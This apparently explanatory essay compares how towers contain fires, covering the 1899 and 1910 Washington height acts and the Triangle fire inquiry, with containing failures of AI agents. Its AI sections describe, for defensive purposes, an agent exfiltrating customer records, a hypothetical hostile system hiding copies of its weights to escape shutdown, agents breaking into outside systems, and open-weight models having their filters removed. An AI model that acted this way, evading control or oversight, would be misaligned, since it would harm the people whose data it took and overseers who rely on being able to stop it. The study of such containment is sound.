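# When capability outruns the means to contain failures: tall buildings and artificial intelligence

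## What it takes to contain a failure in a tower and in an AI system

Tall buildings came into common use before anyone could contain their failures. Cities allowed towers whose upper floors no fire ladder could reach, and often rewrote their rules only after people had died, as New York did after the Triangle factory fire of 1911. Governments and companies now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act too early, their rules may be useless or harmful, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed.

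Containment means keeping a failure from spreading once it has begun, as a self-closing fire door does in a tower. Safer wiring is prevention, because it keeps the fire from starting. In AI, most of the work so far has gone into prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the literature on AI systems escaping human control deals almost entirely with how to prevent such escapes and very little with what to do afterwards.

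### How a tower fire spreads and what stops it

A fire heats nearby material until it ignites, so the fire grows faster the longer it burns. In a tower, flames can break a window, climb the outside wall and enter through the window above. Smoke rises through stairwells and elevator shafts because warm air inside a tall building tends to rise as it would in a chimney. This stack effect can fill upper floors with smoke while the flames are still far below. NYU's *Firefighting procedures* warns that opening doors and windows can feed a fire and let it spread. Of the civilian deaths in high-rise fires that started in apartments, 92 percent occurred in fires that spread beyond the first room.

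Firefighters on the street can rescue people by ladder and spray water through the windows, but only on the lower floors. Angulo (2025), in *Considerations for Instructors*, a training article for the fire service, puts the limit for ladder rescues at the eighth or ninth floor. A jet from a ladder truck may wet the outside wall as high as the 16th floor, which helps against flames climbing from window to window, but above the eighth floor it probably will not get far enough inside to put out a fire. The fire department's reach is the greatest height at which help from outside still works.

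Higher up, crews have to go in. They carry hoses up the stairs and connect them to a standpipe, a fixed water pipe with outlets on the upper floors. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Operational Considerations for Highrise Firefighting* (1996) notes that the trip from the ground floor to the fire often takes longer than the drive from the fire station. The building may have only two narrow stairways, which firefighters going up must share with people trying to get out.

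The Fire Administration describes a fire that shows how much the height of the burning floor matters. In January 1993, more than 400 firefighters went to a fire that began on the sixth floor of the 42-story Bankers Trust building in New York. Heat and smoke drove crews out of the interior, and firefighters finally controlled the fire with water jets from aerial platforms. This would probably have been impossible if the fire had been a few floors higher.

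Two years earlier, a fire had started on the 22nd floor of Meridian Plaza in Philadelphia. The standpipe valves were set wrong and gave too little pressure. The fire then cut both the main and the backup power, which ran through the same shaft. Crews spent nearly an hour dragging a large hose up the stairs, and three firefighters ran out of air and died. After ten hours, commanders pulled everyone out. The fire kept climbing to the 30th floor, where ten sprinkler heads stopped it.

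A sprinkler head is a small valve on a water pipe that opens when the air around it gets hot enough. *No silver bullet*, a short history of fire safety from The Roots of Progress, points out that it combines detection and response in one device, so it can act before anyone arrives. Compartments, which need no water, are parts of a building with fire-resisting walls and floors that hold a fire for a set time, provided the doors close and builders have sealed the holes around pipes and cables. Protected stairs apply the same idea to the escape route, often with fans that blow in clean air to keep smoke out.

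Any of these can fail. Sprinkler systems fail in about one fire in 14, according to Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues' *Report on High-Rise Fireground Field Experiments*. Firefighters can also accidentally undo a building's defenses. In the 1988 fire at the First Interstate Bank tower in Los Angeles, their hoses kept the stairwell doors from closing, a power failure stopped the fans, and the stairs filled with smoke.

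Sprinklers, compartments and protected stairs are built-in protection, meaning they are part of the structure and work before firefighters arrive. Firefighters are outside response. A standpipe is also part of the building, but it counts as outside response because it does nothing until a crew connects a hose. A tall enough building has to rely mainly on built-in protection. The International Code Council's *The International Building Code since 9/11* draws the lesson from the World Trade Center investigation that crews on the ground cannot effectively support a building beyond a certain height, so the protection has to be in the building itself.

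### What AI models and agents are

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of a very large number of internal connections to improve the model's outputs. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time.

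A model on its own only produces an output, such as a paragraph or a piece of code. An agent is a model with tools, accounts or code that let it act over many steps. It can create files, use websites and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human supervision. This makes containment urgent, because an agent can do damage before anyone has looked at its work. In 2026, agents under test broke into outside organizations' systems.

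### The steps of containing an AI failure

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer records, and the agent begins copying them to a server elsewhere. Containing this failure takes five steps.

1. **Detect it.** Someone, or some monitoring program, has to notice. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, hold that this monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.
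2. **Stop the system.** The operator halts the agent, along with any other agents it has started.
3. **Revoke its access.** Passwords and digital keys go on working after the agent stops, and anyone who has obtained them can use them. An agent with an identity of its own makes this easier, because the operator can cancel its permissions without locking out the staff.
4. **Repair what it touched.** The company restores altered files, removes anything the agent left behind and returns its stored memory to an earlier state. For this it needs a reliable log of what the agent did.
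5. **Notify those affected.** Customers and the owners of other systems cannot protect themselves from a breach they have not heard about.

The order is close to ordinary practice in computer security. Gruetzemacher sets out a similar sequence for catastrophic cases (detection, verification, response and recovery) and matches it to the incident-response cycle of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the response stage, responders first cut the system off from the computers, networks or power that it needs, and then remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. If they lift them too soon, the threat could return. A hostile system might, for instance, have hidden copies of its weights on consumer devices. That case is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to password theft, which already happens.

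Gruetzemacher also separates automatic circuit breakers from measures that officials must authorize. A circuit breaker trips when a measured value passes a limit, as when stock exchanges halt trading during a steep fall. It suits accidents in which systems interact too fast for people to follow, and if it fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Authorized measures suit an adversary that adapts. They range from isolating one system to shutting down data centers and, at the extreme, the power supply. Cutting power could itself harm billions of people.

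Circuit breakers are a form of built-in protection, and AI systems have some working equivalents. Casper and colleagues describe a design from Amazon's cloud business that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event, which is roughly what a sprinkler does. They also describe a product from the Chinese company Tencent that is close to a compartment, because it runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel so that a failure in one cannot spread to others on the same machine. An off switch that an engineer has to press is more like a standpipe, which is useful only once somebody reaches it. The evidence behind such devices is uneven. Methods for identifying agents are further along than methods for detecting and remedying harmful behavior, and the monitoring tools are mostly inside individual companies' systems.

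### Why nobody can recall downloadable weights

All five steps assume that someone responsible controls the computer on which the model runs. This is often true, because many developers run their models on machines they control and let customers send requests. These developers can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People can copy them without limit, and the copies still work if the developer deletes the original. Anyone with a copy can disable the filters, retrain the model for a harmful purpose and run it where no developer can see what it does. Casper and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Towers don't pose this problem, because a city can close a dangerous building.

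The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do nearly all of its safety work before release. One promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, removing text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge than methods applied after training did. Attempts to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. After release, the work falls to people who protect possible targets, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

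| | Tower | AI model on machines its developer controls | AI model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safer wiring, fewer open flames | Training and testing before release | Filtering of training data, testing before release |
| Built-in protection | Sprinklers, compartments, protected stairs | Automatic access cut-offs, isolation of each agent | Whatever the new owner leaves in place |
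| Outside response | Firefighters with ladders, hoses and standpipes | Incident responders, national cyber agencies | Agencies and companies that protect the targets |

### Three dates for measuring lag

Lag is the time between when a capability comes into common use and when working means to contain its failures are in place. Measuring it requires three dates: when the capability came into common use, when a working means of containment first existed, and when most of the buildings or AI systems in use had it.

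The middle date separates two problems. Before it, nobody knows how to contain the failure, so the remedy is research. After it, people know how but have not done it, and the remedy is more likely to be law, money or pressure from insurers. Sometimes the means of containment is older than the capability, and then the whole lag is a delay in adoption.

Sprinklers in American high-rises illustrate the third date. Averill and colleagues cite estimates from the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body, that 41 percent of high-rise offices, 45 percent of high-rise hotels and 54 percent of high-rise apartment buildings had no sprinklers. The value of sprinklers had been well understood for years, but if "most" means more than half, only the offices and hotels had passed the third date.

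A safeguard also has to be in service to count as working. When the First Interstate tower burned in 1988, contractors had finished 90 percent of a sprinkler retrofit, including the floors that burned. The valves were shut because the building's managers and the contractors had decided not to open them until the whole job was complete. Someone surveying only the installed pipes would have counted those floors as protected.

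For AI agents, the first date falls around 2025, when deployment rose sharply, according to Casper and colleagues. The other two are harder to determine, partly because each of the five steps may have its own date. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This concerns prevention rather than containment, but it suggests that slow adoption explains at least part of the problem. A tower stands for decades, so the share of towers with sprinklers changes slowly. Developers replace AI models far more often, and a safeguard that most systems have this year may not contain the next generation.

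### What each kind of evidence can show

A law shows when legislators required a protection and for which buildings or systems, but not whether owners complied. Many laws also exempt existing buildings and systems.

Inquiries come closest to explaining how a failure unfolded, but they cover only the failures someone chose to examine. The U.S. Fire Administration picked fires for its report series mainly for the lessons it expected from them, and it let local authorities review the drafts. Such reports can show how protection breaks down, but not how often it works.

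To isolate the effect of crew size, Averill and colleagues timed crews of three to six firefighters at 38 tasks in a vacant 13-story building in Virginia. They calculated that a fire on the tenth floor would have released 60 percent more heat by the time a three-person crew reached it than by the time a six-person crew did. However, the smoke came from a generator and the heat figures from a computer model, and the researchers call the modest building a best case.

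Ninety-two percent of deaths in apartment fires occurred in fires that spread, but this correlation does not prove that stopping the spread would have saved all those people. Some may have died before the fire left the room.

For AI, much of the evidence consists of incident reports, often written by the company whose system failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that in September 2025 it detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with them. Anthropic's report is good evidence that such detection can work, but it cannot show how many other attempts went unnoticed.

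## Laws that tied building height to the reach of ladders and hoses

In the 1890s several large cities legally limited the height of buildings. The congressional papers behind Washington's limits include an estimate of how high a crew could fight a fire, and that estimate is lower than every general limit Congress adopted.

### The Cairo and the Act of 1899

The walls of a large building used to carry its weight, so every added floor required thicker masonry at the bottom. A steel frame carries the weight instead and needs only a thin skin of brick or stone. By the 1890s builders were combining steel frames with elevators and had little technical reason to stop at six or seven floors.

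In February 1894 Thomas Schneider, a Washington architect and developer, took out a permit for the Cairo, a steel-framed apartment house on a street of three- and four-story rowhouses. Early reports put its height at 120 feet, according to H-DC's *Building Height Timeline*, a chronology of the city's height rules. The finished building was about 160 feet tall. Ghosts of DC's *The Cairo Hotel* (2026), a local history, lists the neighbors' fears: lost light and views, a collapse in a strong wind, and a fire that would destroy the whole block because no ladder could reach the 11th floor.

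In July 1894, while the Cairo was still going up, the commissioners who governed the city limited new buildings to 90 feet on residential streets and 110 feet on commercial ones. No new building could be taller than the width of the street in front of it. The commissioners acted quickly, five months after the Cairo's permit, and in response to complaints rather than a deadly fire. Because the rule covered only new buildings, it kept the problem from growing but did nothing for the Cairo's tenants.

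The U.S. Congress turned the commissioners' rules into a statute in March 1899. The *Act To regulate the height of buildings in the District of Columbia* kept the street-width rule and the limits of 90 and 110 feet, and allowed up to 130 feet on business streets 160 feet wide. It exempted federal and municipal buildings.

The Act also had lesser-known rules about materials. A wooden house could rise to 40 feet, a nonfireproof apartment house or hotel to 60, and a nonfireproof business building to 75. Above 75 feet, every new building except a church had to be fireproof, which then meant that its structure would not burn, such as steel encased in brick or tile. The furniture and goods inside could still burn, and the Act did not mention sprinklers or standpipes.

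Congress also had doubts about the steel frames. In a passage from House Report 1704 (1898), reprinted in the Library of Congress' *On the Shelf* (2017), the committee noted that tall buildings had not yet had the "test of time". It warned that steel behind brick could corrode unseen, that the pipes and electric wires in the frame might make this worse, and that in unfavorable conditions such a building might last no more than 75 years. The Cairo is now 132 years old and people live in it, but the committee had little evidence to judge by, since the oldest frames of this kind were then less than 15 years old.

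### The fire chiefs' 85 feet

The estimate of reach comes from a single sentence in a committee report. According to the report, fire chiefs in the large cities seem to agree that it is "absolutely impossible" to fight flames successfully more than 85 feet above the ground with the apparatus then on the market, because the pressure would be too great for any hose and the men could not handle the hose.

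Accounts disagree about which report contains the sentence. Ghosts of DC attributes it to Senate Report 1532, of January 1899. Others place it in House Report 1704, and one widely repeated version names a senator as the author, which makes little sense for a House document. A library catalog lists *Regulating heights of buildings in the District of Columbia*, the title of Report 1704, with the House Committee on the District of Columbia as its only author. The House and Senate committees may have shared a text. Either way, the evidence is secondhand, and the sentence begins "It would seem" and mentions no particular chief, city or test.

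The Act ties the 130-foot limit to the width of the street. This is evidence against some later accounts, which explain the limit as the height that fire equipment could reach, because a hose is no more powerful on a wide street. The 85-foot estimate also cannot simply be the source of the other two limits, 90 and 110 feet, because the commissioners chose them in 1894, more than four years before either committee wrote that estimate down. The commissioners may have asked their own fire department at the time.

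Ghosts of DC sums up the law as a fire chief's warning not to build above 85 feet. But Congress allowed taller buildings on any street that was wide enough. A 130-foot office building could have four floors above 85 feet, where the chiefs reportedly believed nobody could fight a fire.

This was less careless than it looks, because the law required fireproof construction at 75 feet, ten feet below the chiefs' limit. Except in churches, every new private floor above that limit therefore had to be in a building whose structure would not burn. The text does not show that Congress chose 75 feet for this reason, but the law did require some built-in protection at about the height where firefighters could no longer respond from outside.

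### Testing the claim with water pressure

Each foot of height adds about 0.433 pounds per square inch (psi) at the bottom of a water-filled pipe or hose, because a cubic foot of water weighs 62.4 pounds and rests on 144 square inches. A pump must supply this pressure to lift the water, plus enough for a usable jet at the top. Washington's current fire code, in the D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Standpipe Systems* (2024), gives 100 psi as the usual pressure at a standpipe outlet for a 2.5-inch hose.

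| Height | Pressure to lift the water | Pressure at the base, with 100 psi at the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 85 feet (the chiefs' limit) | 37 psi | 137 psi |
| 130 feet (the highest limit in the 1899 Act) | 56 psi | 156 psi |
| 164 feet (the Cairo) | 71 psi | 171 psi |
| 1,000 feet | 433 psi | 533 psi |

These figures leave out friction in the pipe. Friction in a hose rises with its length and with the square of the flow. By the formula American fire crews now use, 300 feet of 2.5-inch hose carrying 250 gallons a minute loses about 38 psi. Suppose a crew in the 1890s ran such a hose from a steam engine in the street to a window 85 feet up. Lifting the water would take 37 psi, friction would take 38, and a plain nozzle would need about 50, for a total of 125 psi. Older hose was rougher inside, but even with twice the friction, the total would be only about 160 psi.

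The chiefs' first reason, that no hose could take the pressure at 85 feet, is wrong by this arithmetic. Fire Engineering's *From Leather to Cotton to Synthetic*, a history of fire hose, reports that fire departments had expected good riveted leather hose to stand 200 psi, and leather was already the older technology. Worn hose would have burst at a lower pressure.

Their second reason holds up better. A jet of water from the street needs at least 37 psi at the nozzle to reach 85 feet even in a vacuum, and much more in air, which breaks the jet into drops. The nozzle also pushes back on the people holding it. The force in pounds is about 1.57 × d² × p, where d is the diameter of the opening in inches and p is the pressure in psi. With a 1⅛-inch opening, the force is roughly 100 pounds at 50 psi, which a few strong men can manage, and 200 pounds at 100 psi, which calls for a fixed mount. Carrying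 the hose up was also hard, because leather hose weighed 84 pounds per 50 feet when empty.

So 85 feet was probably a fair but poorly explained estimate of what crews could do from the street. The explanation matters because it determines the remedy. If hoses burst at that height, a city would have to wait for better ones, but if the problem was getting the water and the hose up there, a standpipe in the stairwell would solve much of it.

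Washington's present code accepts 65 psi at the outlets in a building with sprinklers throughout and no floor higher than 150 feet. Lifting water 150 feet takes another 65 psi, so the base needs about 130 psi before friction. An ordinary fire engine can deliver that pressure. It cannot deliver enough to reach 1,000 feet, so a building that tall needs its own pumps, usually with tanks at several levels.

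### Boston, Chicago, New York and London

Cities with similar steam engines and ladders set different height limits, which suggests that fire equipment did not determine them. Massachusetts set a limit of 125 feet for all its cities in 1891, and Chicago's council chose 130 feet in 1893. London set 80 feet, plus two stories in the roof, in 1894. New York had no general limit on office buildings, although above 150 feet its code required more fire-resistant construction.

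Insurers in Toronto set a much lower threshold. In September 1896, Canadian Architect and Builder's *The Fire Risk in Toronto* reported that underwriters would charge a special rate on buildings of more than four stories. They held that the city's water pressure was ineffective above that height, and that Toronto would need at least twice as many steam fire engines before taller buildings were equally good risks. The charge is better evidence than most statutes of a link between height limits and firefighting reach, because the underwriters based it on the city's equipment and promised to reconsider if the council improved that equipment.

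Elsewhere, height limits clearly had other motives as well. *Testimony of Roger K. Lewis* (2012), an architect's statement to Congress on Washington's limits, lists several: the limits of firefighting and building technology, light and air for the street, respect for the height of existing neighborhoods, and taste. Lewis adds that no formula exists for choosing 90 feet rather than 85 or 95.

In Chicago the real estate board itself asked for a height limit. *Altitudinous Architecture*, a newspaper report on the debate, gives one argument for it, that land values would be more equal if investors spread the same capital over several blocks instead of putting it all into one tower. Owners whose lots were a few streets from the towers stood to gain from this.

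New York waited until 1916 to pass a zoning ordinance, and by then the main complaints were shadow and crowding. American Heritage's *1916 Seventy-five Years Ago* (2024) describes how the 39-story Equitable Building darkened whole blocks of lower Broadway and sped up work on the ordinance, the country's first. It made towers step back from the street as they rose, which produced the "wedding cake" skyscrapers of the 1920s. Barr (2019), in a history of these rules, quotes a public health official who told the city's commission that congestion left people who worked in the high buildings too little time to get back to them.

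London's limit was still in force in 1935, when a committee of the county council proposed raising it to 100 feet. The Spectator's *Higher Houses* (1935) did not object to height in itself if the design was safe and included fire protection. Its concern was light and air, and it called for a ban on buildings twice as high as the street was wide.

A Boston property owner challenged the motives for height limits in court. He wanted to build to 124 feet 6 inches on a corner in a residential district, where acts of 1904 and 1905 had lowered the limit to 80 feet, or 100 in some places. He argued that the acts' real purpose was to keep the skyline regular. This was a serious charge because Massachusetts courts did not allow the state to restrict property for appearance alone.

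In *Welch v. Swasey* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Boston's building height limits, which were stricter outside the commercial district. The justices reasoned that tall buildings might be less dangerous downtown because fire engines might be closer together there, the harbor could supply unlimited salt water, and few people slept in the district at night. On this view, a city can allow taller buildings where its fire service is stronger. But the justices admitted that they did not know the facts and took these points from the city's own brief. They added that a wish to make the city more beautiful would not void the law if the safety reasons were sufficient.

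Lawmakers who cared about the skyline thus had good reason to cite fire in the official record. The 1905 act limited buildings on a few blocks beside the State House to 70 feet, though fires were probably no harder to fight there. Wisconsin's legislature later limited buildings around its capitol in Madison to 90 feet and declared in the statute that the purpose was to protect the capitol from fire. Such declarations are weak evidence of what legislators wanted. The Toronto underwriters had no similar reason to disguise their motives, though they did have a financial interest in charging higher premiums.

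### From a limit to a trigger threshold

The 75-foot rule in Washington's Act was a trigger threshold, a measurable value above which extra duties apply. Owners could go higher if they built better, whereas a cap would have forbidden it. Some AI laws now similarly apply extra duties above a certain amount of training computation.

Washington went further in 1910. The city's commissioners wanted to limit combustible buildings and encourage fireproof ones, according to the House Committee on the District of Columbia's *Height of Buildings in the District of Columbia* (1910). The Act lowered the height threshold for fireproof construction from 75 feet to 60. In return, a fireproof building on a business street could be 20 feet taller than the street was wide, up to the old maximum of 130 feet. Hotels and apartment houses of three or more stories also had to have fireproof walls around any floor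 area above 2,500 square feet. This was an early form of compartment, although the rule was looser than the city's existing regulation.

The International Building Code, which most US states and cities adapt, now treats a building as a high-rise if it has an occupied floor more than 75 feet above the lowest level that fire engines can reach. High-rises need sprinklers, standpipes, emergency power and a room from which commanders can direct the response. The match with the 75-foot limit in the 1899 Act may be a coincidence, since Congress measured to the roof and the modern rule entered American codes in the 1970s.

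The usual explanation for the modern 75-foot figure is the reach of a 100-foot ladder truck, and the geometry fits. A window on a floor 75 feet up has its sill at about 78 feet. By Pythagoras, a 100-foot ladder can reach that sill from up to 62 feet away, which leaves room for parked cars, trees and a strip of lawn. In an apartment house, that floor is roughly the eighth, which the fire instructor Angulo also gives as the limit for ladder rescues.

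Germany's law ties building height to ladder reach most exactly. Its model building code defines a high-rise as a building whose highest occupied floor is more than 22 meters (72 feet) above the ground. The standard German turntable ladder is rated for rescues at a height of 23 meters from a base 12 meters away, and a windowsill is about a meter above the floor. The fire service's ladder can therefore count as a home's second way out up to 22 meters. Above that, the building must have a second staircase or a single staircase with special protection against smoke.

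The German code also ties permission to build to the local fire service's equipment, and few rules anywhere do so as directly. If the windows meant for rescue have sills more than 8 meters up, a builder may rely on ladders only where the fire service has a suitable ladder truck.

England's threshold is 18 meters (59 feet), measured to the floor of the top story. The Building Safety Act 2022 puts residential buildings of at least 18 meters or seven stories under a special regulator, and official guidance calls for protected firefighting shafts from the same height. The evidence that this figure also came from the reach of ladders is weaker, though people often say it did. English rules have used several different heights over the years, and the threshold remains 18 meters even though the London Fire Brigade now has ladders that extend to 64 meters.

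This is a general weakness of thresholds. Builders and inspectors need a fixed number, but the reach of ladders and hoses changes with every new truck and differs from town to town. A fixed limit also gives people a reason to build just below it.

### China's limits and local fire-rescue capacity

China has recently returned to outright caps on building height, and its official notices refer to local firefighting. In April 2020 the housing ministry and the state planning commission told cities generally not to build above 500 meters. New buildings above 100 meters were to suit the size of the city and match its fire-rescue capacity. In June 2021 the housing ministry and other departments applied the same principle to county towns, where most new housing was to have six stories or fewer and buildings were normally not to exceed 18.

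In October 2021, the housing ministry and the Ministry of Emergency Management issued a notice that added height limits based on city population. Cities with fewer than 3 million urban residents may not build above 250 meters and must strictly limit buildings above 150. In larger cities, these thresholds are 500 and 250 meters. Before officials approve housing above 80 meters or a public building above 100, they must consult the fire-rescue service at their own level of government, so that the project matches what the service can handle.

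The caps cannot be based on the reach of ladders, because the tallest ladder platforms on the market extend to little more than 110 meters and the government, as in Washington, permits buildings far taller than its crews can serve from outside. Population may be a rough proxy for the strength of a fire service, but the notices also criticize cities for chasing height for its own sake, so the caps are partly meant to curb waste and vanity. The consultation rule is closer to a real test of capacity, but the notice does not define what counts as a match, and a fire service may find it hard to refuse a tower that the mayor wants.

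### Washington's limit without its fire rationale

The height limit in Washington, D.C., more likely arose from environmental and safety concerns than from a wish to protect views of the Capitol or the Washington Monument, according to a 2014 House report quoted by the Library of Congress. Many Washingtonians believe the limit protects those views, but H-DC notes that no legislation or hearing on the limit cites the height of either structure. Fire was a concern as early as 1791, when Thomas Jefferson advised George Washington to prohibit houses of excessive height, both to make fires easier to put out and to keep the town open and convenient. Washington set a maximum of 40 feet for the walls of houses but suspended the rule five years later.

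Since then the city has acquired standpipes, sprinklers, better pumps and a full fire code, but the limit has hardly changed. In the late 1960s members of Congress introduced bills to allow 230 feet for some uses and even 630 feet, but neither figure became law.

By 2013 the fire provisions had become an afterthought. *Height Controls under the Height Act of 1910* (2013), from a review by the National Capital Planning Commission, the federal planning agency for Washington, goes through the Act section by section. Its reviewer repeatedly recommends repealing the rules on fireproof construction because building codes already cover the matter. The federal and city planners did not discuss those rules and argued instead about the height caps, which the federal side wanted to keep and the city wanted to raise to as much as 200 feet in the historic center.

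In the House the following year, Representative Darrell Issa of California defended the 1910 Act mainly as a way to keep New York-style skyscrapers out of the capital. He mentioned public safety, but according to the Congressional Record (2014), he rested his case on the city's "unique visual requirement". A century earlier, the Boston landowner had tried to attribute a similar argument to Massachusetts, which could have lost its law if he had succeeded.

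Congress loosened the Act in 2014 to let people use rooftop penthouses previously reserved for machinery, but it kept the height caps and some of the old language about fire. The D.C. Code still requires a building on the plaza in front of Union Station to be fireproof and no more than 80 feet high.

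## The Triangle factory fire inquiry of 1911 and 1912

New York's fire ladders reached about 90 feet, but the city let owners build higher. It required fire-resistant materials for the interior as well as the frame only in buildings taller than 150 feet. On March 25, 1911, a fire in a blouse factory between those two heights killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women. Three months later the state legislature created a Factory Investigating Commission.

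The Triangle inquiry was probably the first full inquiry to treat the limit of firefighters' reach as a central problem. The U.S. Department of Labor's history of it, *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, calls it by far the broadest study of workers' safety and health up to that time. The nine commissioners, who included the state legislators Robert Wagner and Al Smith and the labor leader Samuel Gompers, could compel witnesses to testify under oath. They had only $10,000 for expenses, but they heard 222 witnesses before submitting the *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* to the New York legislature in March 1912.

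### The fire and the height of the building

The Triangle Waist Company rented the top three floors of the Asch Building, a loft building near Washington Square in Manhattan with open floors that businesses used for storage, sales or light manufacturing. Near closing time on a Saturday, a match or cigarette set fire to cotton scraps in a wooden bin under a cutting table. Workers threw pails of water on the flames and tried a hose that gave no water before they called the fire department. Most of the deaths were on the ninth floor, where about 310 people worked among 288 sewing machines. Some victims reached a locked door. Others fell or jumped down the elevator shaft, and dozens jumped from the windows.

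Accounts disagree on basic facts. Edward Croker, the city's fire chief at the time, testified that the fire began on the ninth floor of a 12-story building. Fire Marshal William Beers placed its start on the eighth floor, according to the extracts in History Matters' *No Way Out*. Beers is the better witness on this point because his job was to investigate causes and he had taken testimony for ten days. His account also fits the location of the scraps, since the cutters worked on the eighth floor. The building had ten stories, and Croker may have been thinking of lofts of its class, which had up to about 12.

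The Commission's lawyer, Abram Elkus, spoke of 143 deaths in October 1911, and the 1912 report gives 145. The accepted figure is now 146, which History Matters and the U.S. Department of Labor use. In 2011 a researcher identified the last six unnamed victims.

The Asch Building, which still stands, is usually said to be 135 feet tall. This roughly agrees with the Commission's rule of thumb of about 150 feet for 12 stories, which would make ten stories 125 feet. If the stories were equal, the seventh floor was about 81 feet above the street, the eighth 95 and the ninth 108. The fire department's extension ladders were 85 to 90 feet long and could reach only the seventh floor, so people at the ninth-floor windows were about 20 feet above their reach.

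Firefighters also held out nets. In testimony reprinted by Famous Trials, an online archive, Croker said he had often seen people jump from the fifth, sixth or seventh floor into a net and "not get a scratch". At the Asch Building, people who jumped went through the net, which he blamed on the extreme height. He doubted that anyone could make a net strong enough.

A rough calculation suggests that height was only part of the reason the nets failed. A 150-pound person who falls 110 feet and stops within four feet pushes on the net with an average force of about 4,300 pounds, or 360 pounds for each of 12 men holding the rim. A fall from the seventh floor would put about 275 pounds on each man, already a heavy load. But witnesses saw people jump together, and three landing at once from 110 feet would have put more than 1,000 pounds on each man. Croker added that people were jumping before the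 fire department arrived, so even a better net might have come too late.

### Wooden floors in a fireproof building

The Asch Building was legally fireproof, and the fire left its walls and floors largely intact. The Commission compared such a building to a fireproof box with paper in it. The box keeps the fire in one place, but the paper burns just as hot. Washington's height limit had the same weakness.

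New York's building law addressed part of this problem, but only in buildings taller than 150 feet. In those buildings, floor surfaces, doors, window frames and trim had to be metal, metal-covered wood or wood treated to resist fire. In shorter buildings, all of them could be ordinary wood. The Asch Building was 135 feet tall, so the stricter rule did not apply to it.

The Commission's fire adviser, the engineer H. F. J. Porter, described the result as a zone of great danger from the 8th to the 12th story. Ladders could not reach people on those floors, and the interior rule did not cover buildings that low. Porter recommended banning combustible floors and trim in new fireproof buildings above 85 feet, which would have closed this gap almost exactly. Fire chiefs had reportedly given Congress the same figure in the 1890s.

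The Commission found that the taller lofts usually had several stairways, and that a fire in them usually stayed on the floor where it began unless it spread through the windows. But firefighters could not reach their upper floors from outside either, and the law did not tie the number of workers there to the width of the stairs. It required only 250 cubic feet of air per worker, which a high ceiling could provide even on a crowded floor.

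Porter estimated that a stairway about three feet wide could take 12 people from each floor at once. If more tried to enter, they would collide with people coming down from above and jam the stairs. The Asch Building's ninth-floor plan shows stairs 33 inches wide, so by his estimate the two stairways could take 24 of the 310 people who worked on that floor. The estimate is pessimistic, because it assumes that every floor empties at once and counts only the people who fit on the stairs at one time. Even so, the stairs were clearly inadequate for the number of workers. The only outside fire escape led into an enclosed yard.

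Croker wanted to go much further than Porter. In *Fire Prevention* (Croker, 1912), published after he retired, he proposed banning any piece of wood bigger than a man's finger from buildings of more than three stories with a ground area above 25 by 50 feet. He also argued that relying mainly on getting everyone out quickly was futile, and that a better building would confine the fire to a small area so that people on the rest of the floor did not have to run for their lives.

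### "Nobody responsible for anything"

Croker was just as blunt about the city government, telling the commissioners that New York's fault was that there was "nobody responsible for anything". After the fire, the fire, building and health departments had each announced that their records were in order. The police were still investigating, and he did not expect them to ever finish.

The Commission confirmed that six city departments and the state labor department shared responsibility for the safety of factory workers in a fire. Only the police could make a manufacturer move a crate off a fire escape, while the state labor department dealt with crates in the passage leading to it. The building department approved exits when a factory was built, but came back only if someone complained.

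G. I. Harmon, a state labor inspector, visited the Triangle factory on February 27, less than four weeks before the fire, and spent up to two hours there. He first introduced himself at the office, as he always did, and a telephone operator then showed him around. He found the stairway doors unlocked. Elkus suggested that the company could have tidied up while Harmon was still in the office, and Harmon agreed that this was possible.

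Harmon noticed that every stairway door opened inward, which could trap a crowd pressing against it. He reported this but did not order a change, because he thought the halls were too narrow for doors that opened outward. When Elkus asked about the gap of about 18 inches between the machine tables and the wall, Harmon said it was adequate "for people not in a hurry". Another inspector was to follow up on the violations he had found. Croker's complaint about divided responsibility explains only part of the failure, because an official with clear duties had looked at these exits and treated them as ordinary.

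The legislature acted on the division of responsibility before the Commission had finished. The Sullivan-Hoey law of 1911 gave the city's fire department authority over fire safety in factories and let the fire commissioner order people out of a dangerous building. The commissioners thought the law was right in principle but too recent to judge. Porter, however, complained that the new fire prevention bureau was ordering more outside fire escapes, which he considered traps because flames from the windows below could cut them off.

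### The case for sprinklers

Since ladders could not protect workers above the seventh floor, the commissioners looked for protection inside the building. They recommended automatic sprinklers in factory buildings that were over seven stories or 90 feet high, had wooden floors or trim, and had more than 200 people regularly working above the seventh floor. The owner would pay for the system and have one year to install it, with a possible one-year extension. The height threshold was based directly on the reach of ladders, and the recommendation covered existing buildings.

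The Triangle factory would easily have met all three conditions, but a factory with 150 people on its upper floors would not have, even though they would have been just as far from a ladder. The commissioners had said they did not want to be drastic, and the conditions probably reflect this. Other experts wanted a broader rule. J. R. Freeman, an engineer, proposed sprinklers in nearly every factory room larger than 2,000 square feet that held combustible goods. J. P. Gray, president of a manufacturers' insurance company, wanted them wherever factories used inflammable materials or many workers gathered.

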